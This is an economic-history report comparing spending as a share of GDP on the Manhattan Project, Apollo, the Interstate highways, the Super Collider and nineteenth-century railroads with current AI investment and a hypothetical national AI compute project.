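Besides money, the Manhattan Project had a top priority rating, AAA, which put its orders for scarce materials ahead of other buyers'. Its managers also gave up a normal safeguard against waste. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how they skipped pilot plants and went directly from laboratory results to full-scale factories, which led to repeated shutdowns and long troubleshooting. According to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point,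 and Oak Ridge alone used roughly 1 percent of the country's electricity.

### Apollo was about half of NASA

The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts Apollo's spending from 1960 to 1973 at $25.8 billion, or 52 percent of NASA's $49.4 billion total. The rest, which is often mistakenly attributed to Apollo, paid for science probes, satellites, aeronautics and other work. Adding Project Gemini, which rehearsed rendezvous in orbit, and the robotic probes that mapped the Moon brings the lunar effort to $28 billion, or 57 percent.

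The mistake matters most for the peak year, fiscal 1966, when NASA spent $5.93 billion, according to OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*. That was 4.4 percent of federal outlays and 0.78 percent of GDP, while Apollo alone was 2.5 percent of outlays and 0.44 percent of GDP. CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives the 4.4 percent figure and notes that it exceeded the Manhattan Project's share, but this compares a whole agency with a single program. Apollo's own share also exceeded the Manhattan Project's, by a smaller margin.

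Stine makes the opposite error and counts too little. Her total for Apollo is $19.4 billion, from a table that NASA's history office published. Dreier advises against using that table because it leaves out launch sites, space centers, salaries, the tracking network and even some direct costs, such as spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. Dreier's total is within 1.6 percent of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973. Stine's total is a quarter too low, but correcting it raises her peak share only from 0.40 to 0.44 percent of GDP in 1966.

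Even the date of the peak depends on which stage of spending is counted. Congress grants an agency the authority to spend (budget authority), the agency signs contracts (obligations), and then it pays the bills (outlays). NASA's budget authority peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*, and its outlays peaked a year later. Apollo's obligations peaked in fiscal 1967. The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022), the published version of Dreier's data, counts contracts signed, so the budget shares in the first table compare Apollo's contracts with the government's payments. Counting contracts shifts some spending to an earlier year but barely affects the size of the peak.

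### Why Apollo's spending rose so quickly

The Soviet Union put the first person into space in April 1961, and President Kennedy asked that month whether the United States could win a race to the Moon. NASA had already begun studying a landing, so it could answer quickly. Apollo's spending rose from $0.30 billion in fiscal 1961 to $3.17 billion in fiscal 1964, or about 120 percent a year. The four large technology companies are increasing their capital spending more slowly, by 77 percent in 2026, but from a far larger base. As a share of GDP, their spending is rising by about 0.9 percentage points in one year, compared with 0.43 points over three years for Apollo.

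Construction fell from 28 percent of Apollo's spending in fiscal 1963 to less than 1 percent in fiscal 1966. Spending peaked in 1966 for the Saturn rockets and in 1967 for spacecraft. NASA could expand quickly because it bought most of the work from others. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that 80 to 90 percent of NASA's budget went to outside suppliers, and that contractors' staff on the program grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965.

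Federal debt was falling relative to GDP while Apollo's spending rose, so the program did not have to displace much other spending. The historian John Logsdon told CBS News that the budget was favorable in 1961, with the government in surplus and economists calling for more spending to stimulate the economy. The surplus is doubtful, because the budget tables show a deficit of 0.6 percent of GDP for fiscal 1961, after a surplus of 0.1 percent for fiscal 1960.

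### What ended each surge

Scientists had urged the government to build an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but the Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Japan's surrender in August completed the mission. The gap between the Brookings total and Stine's implies about $0.3 billion of further spending after December 1945. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, then took over the country's nuclear work. The surge in spending ended, but the government still had a use for the factories.

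In fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before the first Moon landing, Apollo spending was already 27 percent below its peak. By the end of that year, NASA had committed 84 percent of Apollo's total funding. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts the cost through the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars.

Much of this decline followed from the order of the work. Engineers must design, test and build a rocket before it flies, so costs peak some years before the result. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) attributes the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's move from development into operations.

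Competing demands on the federal budget explain why no program of similar size replaced Apollo. As the Vietnam War grew, annual defense outlays rose by $31 billion between fiscal 1965 and 1968, about ten times Apollo's annual cost. Federal payments to individuals rose by another $17 billion. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history copied on Apollo Explorer, recounts that Apollo suffered little but that NASA postponed the programs meant to follow it. NASA's budget authority fell by 29 percent between fiscal 1965 and 1970, while total federal outlays rose by 65 percent.

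Political support had weakened early too. According to Logsdon, Kennedy worried by September 1963 that the program would hurt him in the next election. Logsdon still thinks Kennedy would have continued it, with Soviet cooperation if possible. The race was over once Americans had landed. In its budget proposal in 1973, NASA stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no more money for it.

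Stine compares both programs with federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis. That research cost $118 billion over 35 years, in 2008 dollars, more than Stine's total for either program, but it never exceeded 0.1 percent of GDP in any year. Stine points out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, an enemy to beat, and the government as the only customer, while energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted and had to produce things that would sell.

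AI developers have a rival to beat but no agreed endpoint, so a single success is less likely to end their spending than it was for Apollo. They also depend on paying customers, so disappointing sales could end it, a risk that neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo faced.

### Epoch AI's estimate for an "AI Manhattan Project"

In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches humans across most tasks. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated what such a program could buy. They assumed that the government would pool private computing resources and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project and Apollo did at their peaks. They used 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy, and 0.8 percent for Apollo,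 or $244 billion.

The larger figure is NASA's share. Apollo's own highest share, 0.49 percent, would give about $150 billion.

Their calculation takes $244 billion a year for three years and assumes that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year. Three years of spending then buy as much as 3.99 years would at the first year's prices (1 + 1.3 + 1.69). The other assumptions are:

- 80 percent of the money goes to hardware
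- each dollar initially buys 22 billion calculations per second
- the chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed
- a less precise number format doubles that speed

Multiplying these gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations for one training run. The result would be about 0.7 × 10²⁹ with $150 billion a year, and about 0.6 × 10²⁹ with the Manhattan Project's $122 billion.

Berg and Ho also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave spending of about $230 billion a year and the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. Their main estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which lies between the two results. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend they expected without a national project.

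Berg and Ho considered power the main physical constraint if all the chips had to work at one site. They estimated that the site would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Plants of more than 3 gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first, to secure turbines or take over existing supply. Berg and Ho concluded that chips would run short before power did.

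The power estimate looks low for the budget. Three years at $244 billion is $732 billion, which would pay for about 19 gigawatts of data centers at Epoch AI's later price of $38 billion per gigawatt. That is two and a half times what Berg and Ho allowed for. Either the money would buy more computing power than they estimated, or the chips would need more electricity. A 19-gigawatt project would require more than twice the gas-fired capacity that companies had planned for 2027, which makes power a more serious obstacle than in their analysis.

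Berg and Ho list other obstacles. A war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, could cut off supply when the government most wanted the project. Heavy government buying could push up chip prices. Developers also need time for trial runs before scaling up a thousandfold, and more money cannot shorten all of that work.

Private companies have already passed the assumed budget. In 2026, the four largest plan to spend three times the $244 billion figure and six times the $122 billion figure. The middle estimate for AI spending inside the United States alone is $416 billion, still 1.7 times the larger figure. But no single developer comes close. As a share of GDP, OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about a third of the Manhattan Project's peak. A national project on Berg and Ho's terms would therefore need little new money and would mainly concentrate what companies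 now spend separately. They estimated that pooling American computing resources would give the largest project four to five times the computing power it would otherwise have.

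## Why did the Interstate highways keep their funding while the Super Collider lost its?

The Interstate highways cost almost five times what Congress expected when it approved full construction in 1956, yet Congress kept funding them for more than 35 years. In 1993 it canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned 54-mile ring under Texas for smashing protons together, after the estimated cost had roughly doubled and a fifth of the work was done. The Interstates took about 0.5 percent of GDP at their peak, compared with about 0.01 percent for the collider, so the burden on the economy doesn't explain the difference.

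### What the Interstates cost

Congress debated the Interstate program in 1955 and 1956 using a $27 billion estimate. According to *The Golden Fleece*, a Federal Highway Administration account, federal engineers had estimated $23.2 billion, at 1954 prices, for 37,700 miles of road. General Lucius Clay, whom President Eisenhower had asked for a financing plan, added $4 billion for city routes and noted that this would not meet all the cities' needs.

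The official estimates below come from FHWA's *Summary of the Interstate Cost Estimate (ICE) Process* (1998). The mileage comes from *The Interstate Highway System* (Lewis, 1982), a Congressional Budget Office study. The mileage in the first two rows is for 1959 and 1966.

| Year of estimate | Total cost ($ billion) | Miles not yet open |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 37.6 | 33,858 |
| 1965 | 46.8 | 19,024 |
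| 1970 | 69.9 | 10,957 |
| 1975 | 89.2 | 5,108 |
| 1979 | 112.9 | 2,723 |

The last estimate of the Interstate system's cost, in 1991, was $128.9 billion, or 4.7 times the original $27.2 billion. Much of the increase was inflation. FHWA attributes 52 percent of the increases after 1965 to higher unit prices and 3 percent to overruns on construction contracts. Most of the rest paid for land, extra lanes, better bridges and higher design standards. Lewis puts the cost of finishing the system, as of 1959, at $124 billion in 1979 dollars. By 1981 the federal government had spent $176 billion in the same dollars and $38.8 billion of work remained, so the real overrun was roughly 70 percent.

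Railway Age's *A Six Decade Long Run Average Cost Analysis of Dwight D. Eisenhower* (2021) lists federal money for Interstate construction by year and adds an assumed 10 percent from the states. Dividing by the GDP figures used above for Apollo gives these shares:

- 1960, the peak: $2.76 billion ÷ $519.8 billion = 0.53 percent
- 1970: $4.38 billion ÷ $1,013.7 billion = 0.43 percent
- 1973: $4.40 billion ÷ $1,313.6 billion = 0.34 percent
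- average of 1960 to 1973: 0.42 percent

Interstate construction spending averaged about 0.25 percent of GDP from 1957 to 1991. Its share fell over time because GDP grew much faster than the construction budget. The average is close to the yearly averages for Apollo and the Manhattan Project, but the Interstate spending lasted 35 years.

The 1960 peak is probably a little too high. Railway Age labels its figures as expenditure, but for 1960, 1965 and 1970 they are within 2 percent of the amounts Congress authorized, which states could spend later. By FHWA's count, states signed about $2.7 billion of contracts a year between the 1961 and 1965 estimates, or 0.46 percent of GDP.

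Figures for all highways are easy to mistake for Interstate spending, but they are much larger. Capital outlay on American roads was $2.1 billion in 1949, before the Interstate program existed, according to FHWA's *Total Disbursements for Highways, by Function*. That was about 0.8 percent of GDP. The Interstates received about 65 percent of authorizations from the federal highway fund until 1973 and less than half from 1974 on.

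### The fuel tax and the trust fund

Congress had first approved a 40,000-mile network in 1944 but set aside no money for it. States could build Interstate routes only with their ordinary federal road grants, which covered half the cost, so every Interstate mile left less money for other main roads. Ten years later, they had completed less than 1 percent of the network.

Under the 1956 law, drivers paid a federal tax of 3 cents on each gallon of fuel, raised to 4 cents in 1959, and the money went into a Highway Trust Fund reserved for roads. The fund paid 90 percent of the cost of each Interstate project, and the state paid the rest. The government divided each year's money among the states according to their share of the remaining work, so that all would finish at about the same time. By mid-1981, 95 percent of the system was open.

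This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that financing mattered, but Congress introduced the separate budget, the 90 percent share and the trust fund together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. The generous terms also raised costs. A state that found more work to do received a larger share of the money but paid only a tenth of the bill. Massachusetts estimated that every 10 cents it spent on Interstates brought in 15 cents of state tax revenue when its construction industry was short of work.

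The fuel tax did not protect the program from inflation either, because it was a fixed number of cents per gallon. Americans also bought more efficient cars after the oil crises, so they paid less tax per mile. In 1979 dollars, Interstate authorizations fell by two thirds, from $9.8 billion in 1970 to $3.3 billion in 1981. Congress never stopped the program, but completion slipped by decades.

### How Congress ended the Super Collider

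In 1987, the Department of Energy told Congress that the collider would cost $5.3 billion and be ready in 1996. In January 1991, it raised the estimate to $8.25 billion and moved completion to 1999. *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes, 1993) is testimony from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. It adds $1.2 billion that the department had left out, including the detectors needed to record the collisions, and at least $1.6 billion for a proposal to lower annual spending and delay completion by another three years.

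Congress voted on the project repeatedly:

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | House | 330 | 93 |
| June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 |
| August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 |
| September 1992 | House | 245 | 143 |
| June 1993 | House | 150 | 280 |
| September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 |
| October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 |

The 1989 vote was on a proposal to cut the collider's funds, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 108*. Three years later, the House voted to leave the collider only $34 million to shut down, as the Los Angeles Times' *The House* (1992) reports. The Senate rescued the project, and the House then accepted $517 million for it. But that House vote was on a whole energy and water bill, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *House Passes SSC Funding Bill; SSC Opponents Outraged* (1992).

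In October 1993, the collider's supporters again tried to avoid a separate vote. AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) reports that they lost 159 to 264, and that the House then instructed its negotiators to end the project. The negotiators did so two days later. AIP's *It's Over* (1993) reports that they redirected the $640 million planned for that year's construction to closing the site, which had almost 15 miles of tunnel.

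By then the project had spent about $2 billion, according to Riordan (2016), a physicist and historian. In March 1994 the Department of Energy put the cost of termination at $568 million, and GAO noted that this left out a $539 million refund that Texas was demanding.

### Testing the explanations

The end of the Cold War is a popular explanation for the collider's loss of funding, but its timing can't be separated from that of the project's rising cost. House support collapsed between 1989 and 1992, as the Soviet Union fell apart and Congress turned to reducing the deficit. The collider's cost estimate also rose by more than half in those years. In *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993), GAO expected no direct national security benefit from the machine. Congress was still willing to pay for some large science projects. In the same week of June 1993 that the House voted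 against the collider, it kept the much more expensive space station by a single vote (AIP, *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station*, 1993).

The collider's benefits were concentrated in Texas, while every state except Alaska received money for Interstate construction, which must have made the highways easier to defend. This difference cannot fully explain the collider's defeat, though, because the House supported the project by more than three to one in 1989, after the government had chosen the Texas site. Texas had 30 House seats in 1993, so at least 113 of the collider's 143 remaining supporters came from other states.

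Poor management hurt the Super Collider. The contractor, a group of research universities, produced its first monthly report on costs and progress in December 1992, after Congress had provided more than $1 billion. In 1991, it had signed magnet contracts worth $117 million more than planned, but it did not begin recording the increase for almost two years. Rezendes complained that Congress could not make informed decisions without timely figures. The Interstates had larger overruns, but Congress received 15 official cost estimates between 1958 and 1991, and each increase came with a public revision.

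The shortfall in foreign money hurt the Super Collider because the government had promised that money. The 1991 budget included $1.7 billion in expected foreign contributions, but only about $15 million had arrived by December 1992. By mid-1993 the department expected only $1.4 billion from all nonfederal sources, most of it from Texas. That left federal taxpayers to pay $9.6 billion of the $11 billion total, though Congress had set a limit of $5.6 billion. Riordan found memos in which White House advisers opposed asking Japan for $1 billion because they feared the request would seem more important than Japanese aid to Russia. He thinks such a contribution might have saved the project.

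Annual budgets made the overruns worse. The laboratory calculated that limiting federal money to $650 million a year would delay completion by 18 months and add $570 million to the cost. At $550 million a year, it could never finish the project under its existing plan, because overhead and inflation would eventually consume most of the budget. Each attempt to save money therefore raised the total cost and gave opponents another overrun to criticize.

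GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) predicted that the collider's funding would become more likely to continue as construction advanced, even if costs rose. This was true of the Interstates, where drivers could use each stretch as soon as it opened. By 1972, when the Interstates' estimated cost reached twice the 1958 figure, about three quarters of the system was already carrying traffic. A collider that is only a fifth built can't run experiments, so the money spent on it had created few users who would miss it.

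Like the Super Collider, the Large Hadron Collider, built by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, was of little use until it was finished, and it had no special tax and little military value. Its cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, yet the project survived, and physicists used the collider to discover the Higgs boson, a particle they had sought for decades. In their history *Tunnel Visions*, Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb credit experienced managers, an existing site and a governing council that shielded the project from yearly political fights. More than 20 nations had also committed money before the council approved the project.

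Multi-year funding is therefore the clearest thing that the Interstates and the European collider shared and the Super Collider lacked. Three cases can't prove that it was decisive, and the space station narrowly survived without it. The Interstates probably kept their funding despite such large overruns because their benefits were widespread and finished stretches were usable before the network was complete.

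Riordan concludes that the Super Collider was too large and expensive for one country to pursue mostly alone. If he means that the country lacked the resources, this is hard to accept, because the $640 million planned for fiscal 1994 was 0.009 percent of a GDP of about $7 trillion. He is more convincing when he argues that a few thousand physicists had too little political influence to defend a budget of billions. He believes that a smaller machine at an existing American laboratory would have survived.

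### Which conditions a state-funded AI project would meet

A public AI project would be useful before it was finished. A computing cluster can run as soon as its first chips have power, and the government could open one building while it constructs the next. If it cancelled the project, it could rent out or sell the machines. The money would therefore be less likely to be wasted than the money spent on the collider's tunnel, but the project would also be easier to cancel.

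An AI project could spread its benefits by placing data centers in many states, although a single giant training site would concentrate the jobs in one place, as the collider did. An AI project would also have a stronger security argument than particle physics had. But that argument depends on rivalry with other countries, and the collider's history suggests that political priorities can change quickly when a rivalry ends.

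Dedicated revenue is the condition an AI project would most clearly lack. No existing tax charges AI users for the system they use, as the fuel tax charged drivers for roads. Congress could create one, such as a levy on commercial computing, or commit money for several years at once. Otherwise, it would vote on the project's funding every year. Delay would be less harmful than it was for the collider in one respect, because a dollar buys more computing power each year, but the chips already installed would age in the meantime.

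Whether a public AI project had good management and outside contributions would depend on how the government set it up. A new agency would have to build an organization and a machine at the same time, as the collider's managers did, while a contract with an experienced data center company would avoid much of that problem. Private partners could share the cost, but counting on their money before they commit it would be risky, as it was with the collider's outside contributions. Opponents could ask why the government doesn't rent computing power from companies already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, just as opponents of the collider asked why American physicists didn't join the European project.

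The servers in an AI cluster would also need replacing much sooner than the highways needed major repairs. Congress treated the Interstates as a one-time construction program, and states made almost no major repairs in the first 15 years. Engineers had designed the early roads to last 15 to 20 years, and in 1982 Lewis estimated that repairs would cost $16 billion over the 1980s, in 1979 dollars. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so a government that paid for an AI cluster with a single construction budget would need more money to replace the servers about six years later.

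## How large was nineteenth-century railroad investment, and who paid for it?

Britain spent 7.3 percent of its GDP on railway construction in 1847, and the United States spent about 5.9 percent of its output on railroads in 1871. Each share is more than ten times the peak for the Manhattan Project, Apollo or the Interstate highways, and around three times the 2.2 percent of GDP that the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. Private investors paid for nearly all of Britain's railways and most of America's, while governments paid for the three later projects.

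### Britain's railway mania

*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) compares yearly railway spending with modern estimates of the size of the British economy. The shares below are calculated from its figures.

| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | GDP (£ million) | Share of GDP | Share of all investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 506 | 1.0% | 17% |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 537 | 2.4% | 28% |
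| 1846 | 30.0 | 580 | 5.2% | 43% |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 604 | 7.3% | 50% |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 580 | 5.7% | 47% |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 588 | 4.2% | 41% |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 534 | 2.5% | 28% |

The same share of today's American GDP would be about $2.4 trillion in one year.

Nobody measured GDP in the 1840s, so railway investment's share of it depends on later estimates. Some contemporaries guessed that the economy produced about £500 million a year, which would put the 1847 share at 8.8 percent. The modern GDP series leaves out taxes on goods. Adding all £58 million of that year's taxes overcorrects for this and lowers the share to 6.6 percent. The figures for total investment are less certain. Gourvish, in *Railways and Economic Growth*, notes that historians disagree even about whether it was railways that first raised British investment above 10 percent of output.

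A more serious error is to count what Parliament authorized as if companies had spent it. Parliament approved about 9,800 miles of line between 1844 and 1848, but the network grew by only 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852. Mitchell (1964), in *The Coming of the Railway and United Kingdom Economic Growth*, warns about an older table that lists the eventual cost of lines under the year they were authorized. The table therefore seems to show more than £10 million of railway spending in both 1833 and 1835, while Odlyzko's figures for actual spending are £0.8 million and £1.6 million.

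### The United States from the 1850s to the 1880s

Before the Civil War, American railroad construction peaked at 2.5 percent of GNP in the year from June 1853 and averaged 1.8 percent over the decade, measured at 1860 prices. These estimates exclude locomotives and cars. They appear in Gallman and Rhode (2020), in *Gallman's Annual Product Series, 1834–1909*, and draw on work by the economic historian Albert Fishlow.

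For later years, Ulmer (1960), in *Appendices and Index to "Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities"*, estimated spending on track, buildings and equipment. Dividing it by Gallman's GNP gives:

| Year | Railroad investment ($ million) | GNP ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 420 | 7,135 | 5.9% |
| 1873 | 262 | 8,333 | 3.1% |
| 1876 | 104 | 8,065 | 1.3% |
| 1881 | 440 | 11,208 | 3.9% |
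| 1885 | 150 | 10,883 | 1.4% |
| 1887 | 275 | 11,739 | 2.3% |

The 1871 peak is a rough estimate. Ulmer sampled state railroad reports for about every third year, starting in 1873, and used changes in miles of track to estimate the other years, so the 1871 figure depends on track mileage and the 1873 sample. When he tested the mileage method on 1912 to 1928, where he knew the true figures, it was off by 12 percent on average and by 46 percent in the worst year. An error of 12 percent would put the 1871 share between 5.2 and 6.6 percent. Ulmer relied on nine-year averages, and the average share for 1870 to 1878 is only 2.9 percent. Gallman also warned against treating his GNP figures as reliable for single years.

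Railroad investment in the 1880s may have been larger than the table suggests. In the 1990s Gallman re-estimated railroad construction from the miles built and Fishlow's costs. In his revised figures, at 1860 prices, construction without equipment was 4.1 percent of GNP in 1881 and 3.1 percent in 1887. The difference in price base explains some of the gap between these figures and the table's, but probably not all.

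Whether estimates include land explains little of the disagreement over the United States. Ulmer excludes land because buying it uses up no labor or materials. Land was only about 2 percent of American railroad capital, and including it would raise the 1871 share from 5.9 to 6.0 percent. Land was expensive in Britain, so including it makes more difference to British totals.

### The mistaken figure of 20 percent

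A claim circulates in online discussions of AI that American railroad spending peaked at about 20 percent of GDP. One forum commenter, tripletao, quoted it and asked where it came from. No annual figure in Ulmer's series comes close to 20 percent. Railroads spent about $2.7 billion over the ten years from 1880 to 1889, which equals 22 percent of GNP for 1889 alone.

That 22 percent covers a whole decade, so it can't be compared directly with the 2.2 percent planned for 2026 alone. Railroad investment averaged 2.8 percent of GNP a year in the 1870s and 2.3 percent in the 1880s. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is therefore close to a typical year of the railroad age, but well below the best railroad years.

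The 20 percent figure may also be a misquotation of the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who estimated that AI capital spending was around 20 percent *of the railroad peak*, with both measured as shares of GDP (quoted in Willison 2025). With a railroad peak of 5.9 percent of GDP, AI spending would be about 1.2 percent, close to what the four companies spent in 2025.

British figures are easy to confuse in the same way. Odlyzko puts railway spending in 1847 at the equivalent of over $1 trillion in the American economy of about 2010. Elsewhere, he gives $4 trillion to $5 trillion, but that figure covers about five years and includes land and legal fees.

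### How British investors paid

To start a British railway, promoters advertised a route and invited the public to apply for shares. An investor typically paid a deposit of £1 on a £20 share, and the company spent the deposits on surveys and on getting its bill through Parliament. It needed Parliament's approval because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. If the bill passed, the company collected the other £19 in installments, known as calls, during construction.

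Paying for shares in instalments let people commit to far more than they could pay at once. Someone with £100 could put down deposits on 100 shares and then owe up to £1,900 over the next few years. It also explains why construction peaked two years after the stock market did. Railway shares were at their highest in July 1845, but the calls for the remaining payments on shares issued in that boom came due over the following years. By the time investors lost enthusiasm, companies had spent so much on half-built lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them.

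Mitchell thinks the money for railways came partly from extra saving, partly from investors who brought funds home from abroad, and partly from lower investment outside railways, probably in stocks of goods. But in Odlyzko's figures, total investment outside railways rose from £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, although the figures may not measure stocks of goods well.

### How private was the American buildout?

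American railroads relied more on government, especially early on. In *Railroads and State Building in the Old South*, Majewski finds that before the Civil War, state and local governments supplied more than half the capital of southern railroads but only 15 to 20 percent in the North and West. He attributes the difference to slavery and to farming methods that kept the South thinly populated, so that its railroads were less profitable and attracted fewer private investors.

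The federal government helped mainly with land. Between 1850 and 1871 it granted railroads about 130 million acres, usually in alternating squares along the route, which the companies could sell to settlers or use as security for loans. It also lent about $65 million in government bonds to the companies building lines to the Pacific, at $16,000 to $48,000 per mile depending on the terrain. The loans were very important to those few lines, but they totaled about two months of the railroad industry's spending in 1871.

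Most of the remaining money came from private buyers of shares and bonds. A typical company mortgaged its line, and bankers sold the bonds in New York and Europe. Unlike dividends, bond interest was due whether or not the company made money.

Foreign investors were important in the first of the two postwar booms. By Gallman and Rhode's figures, the United States borrowed a net $252 million from abroad in 1872, equal to two thirds of that year's railroad investment. Not all of it went to railroads, but the country could hardly have built them so fast without it. In 1881 the United States lent slightly more abroad than it borrowed, so Americans' own savings could have covered the second boom.

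### The crashes and who bore the losses

An index of British railway shares fell by 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, as Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, reports. Many people blamed fraud, above all by George Hudson, who controlled several large lines and had stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko argues that fraud only hid the problem for a while, and that the new lines cost too much and earned too little. His figures allow a rough calculation for one mile of new line:

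| | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £2,000 | £1,300 |
| Running costs | 40% of revenue | 50% of revenue |
| Yearly profit | £1,200 | £650 |
| Return on cost | 6.0% | 2.2% |

The average new line earned less than British government bonds, the safest investment in the country, which paid about 3 percent at the time. No single mistake in the table was ruinous. If revenue and running costs had been as promised, the return would still have been 4 percent despite the higher construction cost.

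Ordinary shareholders took most of the loss. Charlotte Brontë and her sisters had put most of their small inheritance into one of Hudson's lines, whose £50 shares rose to £120 and then fell to £20. Owners of bonds and of preference shares, which paid dividends before ordinary shares did, almost always did well. So did shareholders of small lines that larger companies had bought at high prices.

Investors in 1845 expected new railway lines to succeed because the lines begun during the 1830s boom had eventually done so, even though that boom had also collapsed. Odlyzko argues that by the middle of 1846, public information on traffic already ruled out a repeat of that success.

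*Long Cycles* (Ulmer 1954) describes railroad investment in the United States as coming in "towering waves." Investment had already fallen 38 percent from its peak by September 1873, when Jay Cooke & Company, the bank selling bonds for the Northern Pacific Railroad, failed and set off a panic. Net foreign lending to the United States fell more than half that year. By 1876, railroad investment was 75 percent below its 1871 level. Ahamed (2026), whose book *1873* is about this crash, considers it the most important parallel to today's AI spending.

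Investment fell more steeply after the panic of 1893, from $433 million in 1893 to $48 million in 1896, or from 3.1 to 0.4 percent of GNP. For four years railroads invested less than their property lost in value through wear. By the middle of 1894, courts had placed about 41,000 miles of line in receivership, nearly a quarter of the national network. Receivers kept the trains running while owners and lenders negotiated over what was left. Shareholders often lost their stakes or had to pay in more money to keep them, and many bondholders accepted lower interest.

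### What the railroads were worth to the economy

Investors' losses do not settle whether the railroads were worth building, because a shipper who saves money on freight gains even if the railroad goes bankrupt. The economist Robert Fogel tried to measure this gain in 1964 with a method called social savings. He took the farm goods that railroads carried in 1890 and calculated what it would have cost to move the same goods by canal, river and wagon:

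social saving = quantity shipped × (cost without railroads − cost by rail)

Fogel included indirect costs of water transport, such as the larger stocks that merchants would have needed when canals froze. For farm goods moving between regions, the saving from railroads was about 0.6 percent of GNP. Adding shipments within regions raised it to about 2.7 percent, though Fogel believed that more canals and better roads could have reduced this. He concluded that no single invention, not even the railroad, had been indispensable to American growth.

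Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck returned to the question in 2016 with a different method. They calculated each county's market access, meaning how cheaply it could trade with people everywhere else. In simplified form,

market access of county *o* = Σ (population of county *d* ÷ *τ*^*θ*),

where the sum runs over all other counties *d*, *τ* is the cost of trade between the two counties, and *θ* sets how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. They then measured how much farmland values rose between 1870 and 1890 in counties whose access improved. Applied to a country without railroads, their estimates imply that farmland would have lost about 60 percent of its value. Converted into yearly income, the loss is about 3.2 percent of GNP.

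The two totals are closer than the dispute over them might suggest. They differ mainly because Fogel held shipping patterns fixed and added up the extra freight costs, while land values also reflect how a new line changes where a county sells its goods and whom it competes with. Donaldson and Hornbeck also found that extra canals would have recovered little of the loss, so they were less confident than Fogel that the country could have managed without railroads.

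Gains of 2.7 to 3.2 percent of 1890 output come to between $345 million and $410 million a year. These gains, which are in addition to the railroads' own profits, equal 6 to 7 percent of the network's value, which Ulmer puts at $5.8 billion after depreciation. The true return was probably higher, because both estimates focus on agriculture and leave out passengers and most effects on manufacturing.

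Pereira, Pereira and Hausman, in *Railroad Infrastructure Investments and Economic Development in the Antebellum United States*, report a higher return of 15.5 percent a year before the Civil War. They estimate statistically that each dollar of railroad investment eventually added $4.20 to output, and convert this to a yearly rate by assuming that railroad capital lasted ten years. That is a short life for a railroad, and over thirty years the same $4.20 works out to about 5 percent a year. They also find that railroad building and economic growth each led to more of the other, which makes the effect of the railroads harder to isolate.

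### What railroads imply for private AI spending

British investors put more than 5 percent of the country's output into railroads for three years in a row, so private investors can evidently commit that much to one technology. AI spending has stayed well below that share. If it grew by 40 percent a year and GDP by 5 percent, the four companies would need about four years to match Britain's share in 1847.

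The 7 percent figure comes from a poorer economy with small government and few rival uses for savings, so it is not a proven ceiling. Investors also did not choose that level with full knowledge of the returns. Much of the spending in 1847 met obligations from 1845, and shareholders would probably have spent less if they could have withdrawn. American investment was more sustainable, averaging between 2 and 3 percent of output a year over two decades of booms and busts.

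The railroads also had more time to recover from overbuilding than AI companies will. Accountants at the federal railroad regulator estimated that track and structures lost less than 1 percent of their value a year, and locomotives and cars about 3.5 percent. In 1871, offsetting a year's wear on the whole American network took $62 million, or 0.9 percent of GNP, so most of that year's investment added to the network.

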